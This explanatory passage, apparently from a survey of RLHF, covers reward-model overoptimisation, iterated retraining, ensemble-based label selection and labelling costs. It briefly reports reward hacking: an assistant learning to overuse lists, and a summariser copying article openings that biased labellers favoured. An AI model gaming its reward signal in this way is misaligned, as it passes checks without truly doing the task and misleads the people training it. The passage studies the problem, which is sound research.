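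### Retraining on the optimised policy's answers

The equivalent for a language model is to show people the trained policy's answers, retrain the reward model on their choices, and train the policy again. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model learns from the initial policy's answers, few of which deserve a high reward, so its scores become unreliable as the policy improves. Several developers have therefore repeated the cycle, although each round is slow and expensive.

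*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of labelling with a gold reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation shrank each round as the retrained proxies came closer to the gold model, but it never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. The most robust variant restarted each round from the original policy, which presumably prevents habits learned from one proxy's errors from carrying over, but also left less room for optimisation. Like the other gold-model experiments, the simulation leaves out mistakes by human raters.

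Retraining can help because it changes what the raters see. For example, after Eisenstein and colleagues' assistant learned to overuse lists, a new round of comparisons would have included many more lists, and raters could have marked down the ones that didn't suit the question.

### Using an ensemble to choose what to label

An ensemble could make labelling cheaper by picking the most informative comparisons. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Their method repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that seemed most informative, up to 4,096 labels. They tried three selection rules, which chose the comparison on which the reward models disagreed most, the one the model was least sure about, or the one a randomly chosen ensemble member scored highest. None did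 significantly better than random choice over five runs.

To find out why, they trained one reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. They then compared an ensemble's disagreement about each comparison with its error. The rank correlation was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean disagreement ranked the errors perfectly. The ensemble's averaged predictions were still well calibrated. Many comparisons are so close that people judge them differently, and this aleatoric uncertainty can hide the epistemic uncertainty.

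Gleave and Irving point out that all the comparisons in this test came from an existing pool, and that newly written pairs of summaries might have been more informative. An earlier, similar method by Christiano and colleagues needed fewer labels on about three quarters of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games they tried. The test doesn't show whether to label an optimised policy's answers, since even a random sample of those covers the region the search has reached.

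Eisenstein and colleagues got better results with several pretraining runs, which fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion about sharing one pretrained model. However, those results come from optimisation, not from choosing labels. Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey still lists the efficient use of labels and the design of experiments as topics for future RLHF research.

### What labels cost and what they miss

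Gleave and Irving calculate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each take more than four years of full-time work. Repeating that work for every new policy is rarely practical, but an exact check, if one exists, can replace much of it.

More labels also don't remove mistakes that the labellers make consistently. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and found that their trained model had learned to copy the opening sentences of each article. They attributed this to labellers under time pressure, who used copying as a quick sign of accuracy and so preferred copied text. New comparisons of the copied summaries, made under the same pressure, would probably have favoured copying again.
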